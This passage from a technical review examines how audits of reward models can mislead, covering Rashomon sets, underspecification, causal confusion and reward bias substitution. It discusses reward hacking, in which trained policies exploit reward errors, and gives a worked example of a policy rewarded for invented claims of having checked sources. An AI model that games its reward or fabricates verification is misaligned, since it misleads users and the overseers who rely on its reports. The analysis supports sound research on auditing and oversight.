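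The same approach can bound how much a model relies on particular variables when the auditor cannot inspect the model. Fisher and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. They fitted a class of flexible models to COMPAS scores for 3,373 defendants in Florida and accepted any whose loss was within about 10% of the reference. Across these models, reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, while reliance on age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. They concluded that race and sex play at most a modest role in the scores.

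That conclusion assumes that at least one well-fitting model in the class relies on race and sex, or on proxies for them, as much as COMPAS does. An auditor who has only a reward model's scores would need a similar assumption. Fisher and colleagues simulated what happens when the class is wrong by fitting straight-line models to increasingly curved relations. Intervals based on the Rashomon set still covered the true reliance at moderate curvature, when ordinary bootstrap intervals had begun to fail, but they were two to four times as wide. At stronger curvature both kinds of interval failed, and larger samples generally made matters worse because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate.

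### When one input replaces another

Separate ranges for each input don't show how inputs compensate for one another. In the table, truthfulness and honesty can each have a reliance of 1.00, but every good model relies on at least one of them. If shuffling honesty adds nothing to the loss, shuffling truthfulness adds at least 1.71.

Dong and Rudin capture this with the variable importance cloud. They represent each model in the Rashomon set as a point whose coordinates are the model's reliance on each input. The cloud is the set of these points, which they plot for two inputs at a time. A downward slope means that models relying less on one input have to rely more on the other.

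They used the same Florida records to predict whether 7,214 defendants would reoffend. Some logistic regressions within the tolerance did not rely on race at all. Reliance on race reached a maximum of 1.05, but the models that relied most on prior record, at about 1.13, were below that maximum. Along the edge of the cloud of models, those that relied less on prior record relied more on race, but there was no such trade-off between prior record and age. For a reward model, a plot like this would show which other components can substitute for honesty.

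Dong and Rudin also use the cloud to choose models. In a survey about coffee-shop coupons, they distrusted the answers about whether drivers had somewhere urgent to be, because the survey did not put anyone in an urgent situation. They found a model whose reliance on that input was 1.06 instead of 1.10, with a 3% higher loss. A developer with the same freedom could choose the model in the set with the most reassuring explanation.

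### Listing every model and resampling the data

For some classes of model, an auditor can list the whole Rashomon set instead of calculating its limits. Xin, Zhong and colleagues did this in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) for small decision trees that split on yes/no inputs, the form most rubric items take. Their objective is the error rate plus a penalty for each leaf. The program builds trees piece by piece. If the finished leaves of a partial tree already exceed the permitted objective, it discards that tree and every tree that could grow from it.

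With one setting of the penalty, the program found about a trillion trees within 15% of the best on the COMPAS data. It stores them compactly enough for an auditor to sample them uniformly. Xin and colleagues found that random forests and a Bayesian method, both of which generate many trees, sampled the Rashomon set poorly. Running a randomised training procedure many times therefore does not guarantee finding the range of good models.

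The Rashomon set itself can change a great deal with the data. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) resampled a dataset of 124 cases 500 times, and the number of good trees ranged from ten to more than ten thousand across resamples. On a scale where 0 means no importance, one input's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst would conclude from the first resample that good models can do without the input, and from the second that they all need it.

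Their remedy is to average over the resamples. The Rashomon Importance Distribution for input j is

RIDⱼ(k) = average over resampled datasets of [share of models in the Rashomon set whose importance for j is at most k].

It therefore describes the distribution of importance among good models, including its extremes. Donnelly and colleagues tested it on four simulated problems with known answers. The method separated relevant inputs from irrelevant ones, and its intervals contained 95% of the true importance values calculated on fresh datasets. Several other methods also identified the relevant inputs, but for at least one input, their intervals contained almost none of the true values.

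They then looked for genes that predict high levels of HIV in infected cells. On average over 738 resamples, 78.4% of good trees gave positive importance to a little-studied gene called LINC00486. Yet in 96.2% of the resamples, the range of importance for that gene included zero, because a few good trees did not use it.

The 78.4% is the more useful figure for a biologist deciding which gene to study next. The exceptions also matter for oversight, because a developer deploys one reward model and it may be one of them. A finding that most good models reward honesty is evidence about a model the auditor has not seen, but it cannot replace checking the one in use.

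Donnelly and colleagues' guarantee that the method recovers the true importance also assumes that as a model's loss approaches the true model's, its importance values do too. Correlation makes this assumption less reliable. In the example, the possible error in honesty's weight shrinks only with the square root of the tolerance, and it is multiplied by the square root of the VIF. If truthfulness and honesty were identical, even a tolerance of zero would not determine how to divide the weight between them.

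### Who decides what counts as equally good?

The auditor chooses the tolerance, and conclusions about honesty depend on that choice. Fisher and colleagues set theirs at 10% of the cross-validated loss, while Dong and Rudin illustrate their method with 5%. In the example, honesty's weight ranges from 0.27 to 0.73 with a tolerance of 0.01 and from −0.23 to 1.23 with a tolerance of 0.10. An auditor using the smaller tolerance could say that every good model rewards honesty, but with the larger one, some good models penalise it.

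The conclusion changes at a tolerance of 0.0475, honesty's LOCO value, because the best model without honesty then joins the set. The threshold for conciseness is 0.25. An auditor who reports the threshold doesn't have to defend one tolerance. The auditor can write that "every weighted sum within 4.7% of the best loss gives honesty a positive weight", and readers can judge whether developers would ignore a 4.7% difference in loss. A developer who would accept slightly worse predictions to save the running costs of a judge by dropping it has already shown a tolerance at least that large.

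A critic could object that the set includes models nobody would train, and the example seems to support this. If each part of the ellipsoid counts in proportion to its volume, as in Donnelly and colleagues' method, about 90% of the set gives honesty a weight between 0.13 and 0.87, and only 3% gives it less than 0.1. A developer who fits all three weights by least squares to plenty of data will get an honesty weight near 0.5.

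The models at the edge of the set make up little of its volume, but volume is a poor guide to which models developers choose. Best-subset selection, a common way to save money, can produce 0.95T + 0.5C when limited to two components. This model is in the set, at its edge, and puts no weight on honesty.

The objection does apply to models that break a rule the developer will enforce. If the rule is that no weight may be negative, the auditor should leave models with negative weights out of the class. In the example, this only changes honesty's lower limit from −0.01 to 0. The class can also be too narrow. A range for weighted sums does not cover a neural network that combines the same scores, even if the network fits better.

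### Ten judges and two models

In a real example, Sprejer and colleagues trained two kinds of model to predict ratings from ten judges' scores. The judges scored 2,000 samples from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts and chatbot answers. For each sample, the researchers randomly chose one of 14 simulated personas to provide the rating.

One was an additive model, which gives each judge its own smooth curve and adds up the results:

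reward = s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + s₁₀(x₁₀).

The other was a small neural network, in which the effect of one judge's score can also depend on another's. Neither model is clearly the better predictor. The additive model explained 57.5% of the variance in the ratings (R² = 0.575) and the network 57.8%. When the researchers used the average of all 14 personas' ratings instead, the order reversed, with 69.5% for the additive model and 69.0% for the network.

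Sprejer and colleagues report importance only for the additive model. Truthfulness, instruction following, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency ranked highest, while honesty, harmlessness and explanatory depth ranked lowest. They suggest such rankings could help developers remove redundant judges, but they call the low rank of harmlessness concerning for safety-critical uses.

They define a judge's importance as 1 minus the p-value of its curve. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this strong if the judge added nothing. It measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, which depends on both the sample size and the size of the effect. If the fitted weights in the example were exactly right, honesty would score about 0.88 and conciseness more than 0.999 with 50 ratings. With 800 ratings, both would score almost exactly 1, even though the raters had not changed.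 A judge that added nothing would still score 0.5 on average.

A judge's p-value, like its LOCO score, depends on what the other judges already explain. The truthfulness and honesty judges probably overlap somewhat, because the instructions for both mention uncertainty. The honesty judge looks for suitable expressions of uncertainty, and the truthfulness judge reserves its top mark for answers that are careful about uncertainty. Honesty's low score therefore need not mean that the raters cared little about it. Sprejer and colleagues do not report the correlations between judges, which would help settle this.

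They tested whether the ranking is stable by training the additive model 20 times, varying the strength of its smoothing penalty by up to 20% and the number of pieces in its curves by up to two. From how little the importance scores changed, they conclude that the model captures consistent patterns in preferences instead of fitting noise.

The reruns show that the ranking does not depend on the exact settings, but they are a weak test of anything else, because small changes to a penalty produce similar models. Suppose a developer fitted the example with a penalty of 0.1 on the squared weights. Honesty's weight would be 0.475, and changing the penalty by 20% either way would move it only to 0.470 or 0.480. An auditor who saw only these runs would think the weight was settled, even though it ranges from −0.01 to 1.01 among models with losses within 5% of the best.

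Sprejer and colleagues do not describe drawing new samples for the reruns, so the stability they report may not carry over to new answers or new ratings. They also do not use the reruns to look for additive models that fit about as well but use the judges differently. The paper's baselines suggest that such models exist. The best linear baseline, apparently the plain average of the ten judges' scores rescaled to fit the ratings, reached an R² of 0.544. Its squared error is about 7% higher than the additive model's, which is within the 10% tolerance that Fisher and colleagues used for COMPAS. A plain average is an additive model, and it gives honesty and harmlessness the same weight as truthfulness.

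An auditor with the data could find the full range of importance using Fisher and colleagues' method for penalised linear models. The method applies because an additive model is linear in its coefficients once the pieces of its curves are fixed. The auditor would shuffle the honesty scores, find the lowest and highest reliance on honesty among models whose fit is within a stated tolerance, and repeat this for honesty and truthfulness together. If even the highest reliance on honesty were close to 1, honesty's low ranking would hold for every additive model within that tolerance.

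The network might make almost the same predictions as the additive model while depending on different judges, so it needs separate study. Sprejer and colleagues leave its importance scores to future work and suggest permutation as one method.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) use the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for cases where models of similar accuracy give the same prediction for the same input but base it on different features. They trained groups of 100 neural networks on three tabular and two image datasets. Within each group, they varied only the starting weights, only the order of the training data, only the random switching-off of units during training, or all three. They then used four attribution methods to compare networks that agreed on a prediction.

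Changing the starting weights often produced fewer near-optimal networks than the other changes, but those networks' predictions differed more. On the tabular data, they also generally shared the fewest top-ranked features. The number of near-optimal networks is therefore a poor guide to how much their explanations differ. These networks were classifiers, so the results do not show how much retrained neural reward models would differ. They do suggest that an auditor of the ten-judge network should vary the starting weights and compare importance scores as well as accuracy.

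### Is a learned rubric the only good one?

A written description of a reward model raises the same problem. Sodhi and colleagues call their rubric-writing method Automated Rubric Grader Optimization, or ARGO. It looks for the rubric that minimises

average of KL(P_reward model, P_judge with rubric),

where each P is the probability of preferring one answer to another, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the judge's probabilities are from the reward model's. Reinforcement learning makes the rubrics that match best more likely, and feedback on earlier attempts goes into the prompt for the next round.

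The Rashomon set here would contain every rubric whose divergence is within some tolerance of the lowest. Sodhi and colleagues do not estimate how varied that set is. They publish extracts from one of the top-scoring rubrics for each of two reward models, one trained on ordinary users' choices and the other on the choices of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The judge agrees with the ordinary users' reward model on 76% of comparisons, but two rubrics that each reach 76% could disagree with each other on as many as 48%.

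Rubrics can also differ in wording without producing different judgments. Because the judge is a capable LLM, it may penalise false statements whether or not the rubric mentions them. Accuracy's position on the list would then be a poor measure of how much it affects the verdicts.

The rubrics changed form during the search. For the experts' reward model, early rubrics capped an answer's score if it broke certain rules. Later ones gave percentages, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. The last and most accurate rubric dropped most of the caps and percentages and left the judge to weigh the criteria. Since these rubrics differed in accuracy, they do not belong to one Rashomon set. But they show that an auditor should not read much into a figure such as "20% for accuracy", which disappeared as the rubrics improved.

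Sodhi and colleagues base their warning about made-up facts on the ordinary users' rubric. They say rubrics for this reward model consistently favoured concrete deliverables and confident acceptance of the user's premise, so they evidently saw the pattern more than once, but they do not say how many of the top rubrics shared it. If all the rubrics came from one search, even a count would be weaker evidence than it seemed, because each round builds on earlier attempts and can repeat their wording.

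The comparison between the two groups has the same weakness. Sodhi and colleagues attribute the differences between the rubrics to the groups' preferences and to the different prompts and answers they saw. Chance in the search could be a third cause. Running ARGO several times on the same reward model would show how much rubrics differ by chance. Applying each group's rubric to the other group's reward model would show whether the differences in wording affect the verdicts.

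Some of their evidence does not depend on finding the right rubric. They also applied ARGO to a reward model for web pages, and the rubric put visual presentation ahead of working features. In one pair of pages they give, the reward model preferred the page with the better layout, although its buttons were broken. That preference exists whichever rubric describes the reward model best, though one pair cannot show how common such preferences are.

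## Do reward models trained on the same preferences end up rewarding different things?

A Rashomon set contains reward models that a developer could have trained. Several research teams have trained many reward models on the same preferences and compared them. The models usually do about equally well on familiar answers but often disagree about unfamiliar ones, including the answers an AI system learns to write when developers train it against one of these models.

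Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in a 2022 paper. A training procedure is underspecified if the models it produces perform reliably on test data that resemble the training data but differ from one another on other data. The researchers retrained models in medical imaging and other fields, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. Models with similar test scores behaved differently under new conditions.

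### Twenty-five reward models per task

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) looked for underspecification in reward models. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch, with different seeds for the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, again with different seeds, to get 25 reward models. They did this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully, and writing summaries that agree with their source.

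The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the same source as the training data. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries and 69.2% on helpfulness, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points.

The models diverged when the researchers used them for best-of-n selection, in which a policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Given 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different ones more than half the time on both Reddit summaries and helpfulness, at every model size.

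That might not matter if the best few answers were about equally good, so the researchers also had other reward models score each model's top answer. Some drop in score is inevitable, because the answer a model scores highest is often one it overrates. But reward models with the same pretraining seed as the model that chose the answer scored it considerably higher than those with a different seed. Fine-tuning on the same preferences had not removed the differences left by pretraining, and the gap also appeared in larger models.

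The reward models disagreed more as the researchers trained a policy by reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, especially for pairs with different pretraining seeds and when only a weak penalty kept the policy close to its starting point.

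### Newer reward models

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models from Google's Gemma 2B on the same data with the same settings, and report that the models disagreed substantially. For instance, the ten models' scores for one correct answer about who created Superman varied widely. Such variation is harmless if the models differ only by a constant added to all of a model's scores for the same prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues had guarded against such shifts with a small penalty that pulled the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

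A reward model's overall benchmark score can be stable across training runs while its scores on parts of the benchmark vary more. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a reward model retrained with five seeds and tested on RewardBench 2. The variation between seeds was about 0.011 for the overall score but 0.072 for the questions about ties, which have several equally correct answers. With the random choices held fixed, the variation on ties fell to 0.008, so most of it came from chance in training.

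The base model, which developers fine-tune to make a reward model, has a more systematic effect. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every entry in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual success higher than models built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, yet the Llama version gave its highest score to "Freedom" and the Gemma version to "Love".

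The researchers then trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stabilised. Largely removing the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both.

One-word answers are a narrow test, and ordinary preference data may contain little about such questions. The untuned base models already showed the same leanings, so the reward models apparently kept them where the comparisons gave little reason to change them. A claim that a reward model favors freedom could be true, but an auditor could learn nothing from it about the people who compared the answers.

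These results extend the basic finding well beyond T5. But none of the three newer experiments separates the effects of pretraining seeds from those of fine-tuning seeds, so they don't show how much current reward models differ because of chance in pretraining.

### When more data cannot settle the question

Some of this disagreement is noise, which developers can reduce by collecting more data or averaging several models. Some remains however many comparisons they collect, because several different rewards fit the same preferences.

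Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a reward partially identifiable in that case. They also work out when this is harmless. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce with unlimited sampling, and let g(R) be whatever the developer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy. The ambiguity does no harm if, for every pair of rewards,

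f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

A developer can add a constant to every score for a prompt without changing the best policy, so the constant passes this test.

Preferences may not determine the size of the gaps between a reward model's scores. If raters always picked the better answer, their choices would reveal how the answers rank but not how large the gaps are. The gaps matter in reinforcement learning because it weighs reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty. The Bradley–Terry model infers the gaps from how often raters disagree, which works only if people make errors in the way the formula assumes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) raises a similar concern about inferring goals from behaviour. Any practical model of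 how preferences lead to choices is partly wrong, which may cause systematic errors.

The rated answers may also be insufficient to determine the reward. If every answer's truthfulness score equaled its honesty score, the developer could not distinguish models A and B by collecting more ratings, and would need answers on which the two scores differ.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from an ambiguous source is at least as ambiguous as the source. An attribution method therefore cannot recover a preference that the comparisons left undetermined, however well it describes the fitted model.

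### Causal confusion

A reward model may learn to reward something that accompanies good answers instead of what makes them good. This is known as causal confusion, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it "reward confusion" when it happens in reward learning.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied reward learning with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They wrote a true reward for each of three tasks and used it to label 52,326 comparisons between robot movements. They fitted a reward model to these comparisons, trained one policy on the fitted reward and another on the true reward, and counted how often each policy succeeded.

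| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with fitted reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The fitted rewards scored the failing policies above the successful ones, so the training algorithm was not at fault. In most training examples for the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference in position, which becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth. The policy therefore learned to move the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

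The reward was right to depend on the spoon's position, but it used position wrongly for movements that the data hardly covered. An importance score for position would have looked reassuring despite this error. A few comparisons with the spoon behind the patient's head might have helped, but more comparisons like those already in the data would not have helped much.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles, from the reaching task greatly improved the trained policy but raised accuracy on test comparisons only slightly. Across their experiments, Tien and colleagues found that this accuracy poorly predicted how well the policy would perform. These were small simulated tasks with a known true reward. Developers have no such reward to check chatbot answers against, so the same kind of failure would be harder to notice there.

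### Why training a policy exposes the difference

Suppose an answer is very truthful, rather dishonest and average in conciseness (T = 2, H = −1, C = 0). Model A gives it 2 and model B gives it 0.5. Both models give 1 to an answer with T = 1, H = 1 and C = 0, so they rank the two answers in opposite order. In the audit data, a gap of 3 between truthfulness and honesty lies 6.7 standard deviations from the mean. Only about 1 answer in 100 billion would have a gap that large in this direction, so an audit of ordinary answers would almost certainly not include one.

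A policy has its own distribution of answers, however, and training changes it. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, reinforcement learning that works perfectly ends at

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the probability that the starting policy writes answer y, and π(y) is the probability after training. High-scoring answers become more common, and they bring along whatever tends to accompany a high score in this policy's own writing.

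Suppose β = 1 and the starting policy's scores follow a normal distribution with the same means and variances as the audit data, and the same correlation of 0.9 between truthfulness and honesty. Training against model A then raises average truthfulness by 1 and average honesty by 0.9, even though model A gives no weight to honesty.

Now suppose the policy tends to support its most accurate answers with invented claims about having checked sources, so that truthfulness and honesty have a correlation of −0.5 in its own answers. Training against model A still raises truthfulness by 1, but it lowers honesty by 0.5. Training against model B raises both by 0.25. Before training, truthfulness exceeds honesty by 3 or more in about 4% of this policy's answers. Training against A increases that share to 19%, while training against B leaves it at 4%.

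The overall ratings would not reveal the problem either. If raters scored the new answers the same way as before, their average rating would rise by 0.5 under both models, because under A the extra truthfulness makes up for the lost honesty.

### Reward bias substitution

When developers find that a reward model favours an irrelevant trait, such as length, they often try to remove that preference. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that training may then push the policy towards another irrelevant trait that the reward also favours.

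In their basic setup, a developer regresses the reward on a list of traits over the audit data, then subtracts the unwanted one:

corrected reward = reward − gᵢ × φᵢ,

where φᵢ is the amount of trait i in an answer and gᵢ is its regression coefficient. Repeating the regression on the same audit data now gives trait i a coefficient of exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. The correction passes this check by construction, whatever it does to a policy.

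To classify the result, Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward:

| Change in true quality | No other irrelevant trait changes | Another irrelevant trait changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No visible effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

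They then prove that audit data cannot distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, bias substitution or overcorrection. The proof constructs four cases, one for each outcome, with the same reward model, correction, audit data and true reward but different starting policies. Any score computed without reference to the policy must therefore be the same in all four, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the audit data. Similarly, in the example, changing the correlation in the starting policy's answers was enough to turn a rise in honesty into a fall.

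This result also applies to SHAP values, permutation importance, LOCO and fitted weights when the auditor computes them from audit data. They can still support claims about the reward model, but no claim about the trained policy follows from them alone.

Audit scores may still be useful predictors, since the theorem concerns only what they can guarantee. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Xueru Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. The models' benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning, as judged by the other reward models.

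An auditor can also avoid the theorem's main assumption by using the starting policy's own answers as audit data. The auditor can then, in principle, use the formula for π(y) to predict the trained policy's average traits, but the prediction may depend on answers too rare to appear in the sample.

According to a second theorem, the auditor can identify the outcome by also examining answers from the policies trained before and after the correction. The result follows almost directly from how the paper defines the outcomes, and it requires a good measure of true quality and a complete list of irrelevant traits, both of which are hard to obtain for open-ended answers.

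### Shorter answers, less accurate answers

To show bias substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps against Skywork-Reward-V2, a widely used type of reward model. They subtracted λ points of reward for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in an answer, and trained four policies at each of three values of λ.

| | No penalty (λ = 0) | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
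| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but at λ = 8 the policy also answered far fewer trivia questions correctly and stated slightly more confidence in its answers. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed close to those of the starting model, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the decline. Scores on a sycophancy test did not change significantly.

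Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from length to confidence. They reason that a length penalty discourages hedging, and other researchers have found that reward models favour confident answers. Accuracy clearly fell, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the reward depended more on confidence in the trained policies' answers. The experiment used only one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so the results might differ with others.

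A second experiment tested two published corrections for length on five reward models. For each prompt, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers and the reward model chose one. The first correction, by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, this cut the mean absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers. Among answers to the same prompt, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Best-of-n selection compares only answers to the same prompt, so the correction did not reduce the correlation relevant to selection.

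The chosen answers became significantly worse for two of the five reward models and significantly better for two others. The second correction, which removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal state, improved the chosen answers for four of the models and made them worse for the fifth. Fein and Lamparth helped develop this method, but they also report its failure.

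Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published attempts to correct such biases. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although two of those declines appeared only in the new experiment just described. Another twelve reported better policies but did not track enough other traits to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's true quality. None provided all the evidence that the paper's demanding definition of success requires, but this does not mean that the corrections failed.

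The survey includes the 19-head reward model by Wang and colleagues. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other heads, chosen so that the head no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. But the model's prompt-dependent layer recombines the heads, so the final reward can still correlate with verbosity. They tested the reward model on a benchmark but did not train a policy with it.

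### Can developers contain the problem?

Developers can combine several reward models, stop training before the policy moves too far, and collect new labels as the policy changes. There is evidence for each of these precautions, and a developer might argue that they keep the damage small.

Eisenstein and colleagues combined reward models in groups of five. On Reddit posts, summaries chosen by five models with different pretraining seeds beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models that shared a pretraining seed and 85.3% for a single model. A larger reward model judged these comparisons. In reinforcement learning, groups with different pretraining seeds also led to the least reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward and true quality falls.

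But a group of reward models cannot correct an error that all of them share. After the researchers trained an assistant against such a group, about half its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and policies trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers. The reward models agreed that these answers were good, so comparing their scores did not reveal the problem.

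Averaging can also fail when the models disagree. Averaging the scores of models A and B ranks the dishonest answer (T = 2, H = −1) above the honest one (T = 1, H = 1), by 1.25 to 1. Using the lower of the two scores would rank the honest answer first, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that this method generally worked less well than the alternatives.

Banerjee and colleagues instead penalise a policy more for moving towards answers whose scores are uncertain. They prove that, under their assumptions, this makes the trained policy no more likely to end up worse than the starting one. In their experiments, it also made the quality of trained policies vary less. But the proof assumes that errors on different answers are independent and average out to zero, and a shared preference for lists violates both assumptions.

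Limiting training also helps. Eisenstein and colleagues saw clear reward hacking in reinforcement learning, which moved policies much further from their starting point than best-of-n selection did. The length experiment partly supports this, since 600 steps without a length penalty did no measurable harm. But 600 steps with a heavy penalty did cause harm, so a training limit that is safe for one reward may not be safe after a developer corrects that reward.

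Collecting new labels is the most direct way to address the difference between audit data and policy answers. In the example, it takes about 330 ratings of ordinary answers to detect that model A fits worse than model B. About 30 ratings are enough when they come from the policy whose answers have a correlation of −0.5 between truthfulness and honesty, because model A's loss on those answers is 1.75. Tien and colleagues likewise recommend using broader data and asking for new preferences where they would resolve the most uncertainty.

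This works only if raters notice what has gone wrong. A false claim to have checked sources may be hard to detect, and Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that people miss more factual errors when an answer sounds assertive. If training favours answers that fool the raters, new labels from the same raters may reinforce the problem.

Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend testing a corrected reward on at least two starting policies, using best-of-n selection or a short training run. Developers should report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Even if the results are good, the policy could still have moved towards a trait that nobody measured.

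## Do the components measure what their labels say?

SHAP values, LOCO and fitted weights are calculated from a component's scores, regardless of its name. Suppose the score labelled "honesty" in the example actually measures polish, which has a correlation of 0.9 with truthfulness. Suppose also that the raters value polish and truthfulness equally and don't care about honesty. Every figure for "honesty" would stay the same, including its weight of 0.5. More ratings would make the estimate more precise, but the claim that the reward model rewards honesty would still be false.

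An auditor needs evidence from outside the reward model to check whether a score labeled "honesty" measures honesty. The score should agree with independent measurements of honesty, and agree with them more closely than with measurements of anything else. Without the second requirement, a score that actually measures polish could pass if honest answers also tend to be polished.

### The 19 heads of ArmoRM

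The reward model with 19 objective heads by Wang and colleagues is called ArmoRM. It scores an answer in four steps:

1. A language model reads the prompt and the answer, and a linear layer turns its final internal state into 19 scores.
2. The model subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each score.
3. A small neural network, called the gate, reads the prompt but not the answer. It produces 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1.
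4. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

As a formula,

reward = Σ gᵢ(prompt) × (rᵢ − λᵢ × r_verbosity),

where rᵢ is the score from head i, gᵢ is its weight for this prompt, and λᵢ is the fixed multiple of verbosity to subtract.

The heads learned from eight datasets with different raters. About 200 people in the United States rated the answers in HelpSteer, the source of the verbosity head. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, the source of the honesty and truthfulness heads. The honesty head therefore predicts the honesty rating GPT-4 would give, which may differ from an informed person's rating. ArmoRM also has two helpfulness heads, one from each dataset. Wang and colleagues kept them separate because the raters and the rating instructions differed, so the label "helpfulness" is incomplete without the rater specified.

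The verbosity correction changes what the components measure. Wang and colleagues introduced it because most of the objectives were highly correlated with verbosity. Suppose the honesty and verbosity scores both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The correction then subtracts 0.6 times the verbosity score from the honesty score. If two answers have equal honesty scores but one is a standard deviation more verbose, the more verbose answer's adjusted honesty score is 0.6 lower.

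Because of the gate, honesty has no single weight in ArmoRM. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a library for studying the internals of reward models, warns that representing the whole reward by one fixed direction would be misleading. For overall summaries, the library uses the plain average of the 19 heads as an approximation. Five of those heads rate code, so they make up 26% of the average even when the prompt doesn't involve programming.

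Some researchers already use the heads to evaluate policies. In one experiment, *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained policies on preferences derived from pairs of ArmoRM objectives and judged the results by the scores of five heads. If a head measures the wrong thing, researchers can report an improvement in a quality that has not improved.

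### How to test a head

Wang and colleagues tested ArmoRM's final reward on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known correct choices. It scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the single-score reward model whose network it reused. This is good evidence that the combined reward works, but not that the labels are accurate, because swapping the names of two heads would leave every reward unchanged. *Probing Preference Representations* points out that tests on a fixed set of comparisons typically don't show how well a model performs on each dimension of preference.

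Checking how often each head gives the preferred answer a higher score can also mislead an auditor. In the example, the conciseness score measures conciseness perfectly, but it is higher for the answer with the better overall rating only 61% of the time, because the raters also care about other things. The truthfulness score is higher for that answer 72% of the time, and mislabelling it "honesty" would not change that figure.

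A better test uses pairs of answers that differ in one quality and match on the others. If two answers are equally truthful but one is more honest, a real honesty score will be higher for the more honest answer, while a truthfulness score mislabeled as honesty will do no better than chance at picking it. Such pairs are scarce when qualities are correlated. In the example, only about one in ten pairs with equal truthfulness differ by at least a standard deviation in honesty, compared with about half of all pairs.

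*HelpSteer2* provides human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so an auditor could use it to build matched pairs for the ArmoRM heads with those names. It has no honesty ratings, so testing the honesty head would require new answers whose honesty somebody can verify, such as pairs that differ only in whether the writer checked a source. The auditor also has to match the names to the 19 outputs in the right order, because a mismatch would make valid heads look invalid.

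### Errors that judges share

Developers often average several LLM judges to reduce error. This works well only if the judges make different mistakes. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of k judges has an error variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / k].

Averaging ten judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 reduces the error variance only to 0.55σ², which is higher than the 0.5σ² from averaging two independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot bring the variance below 0.5σ².

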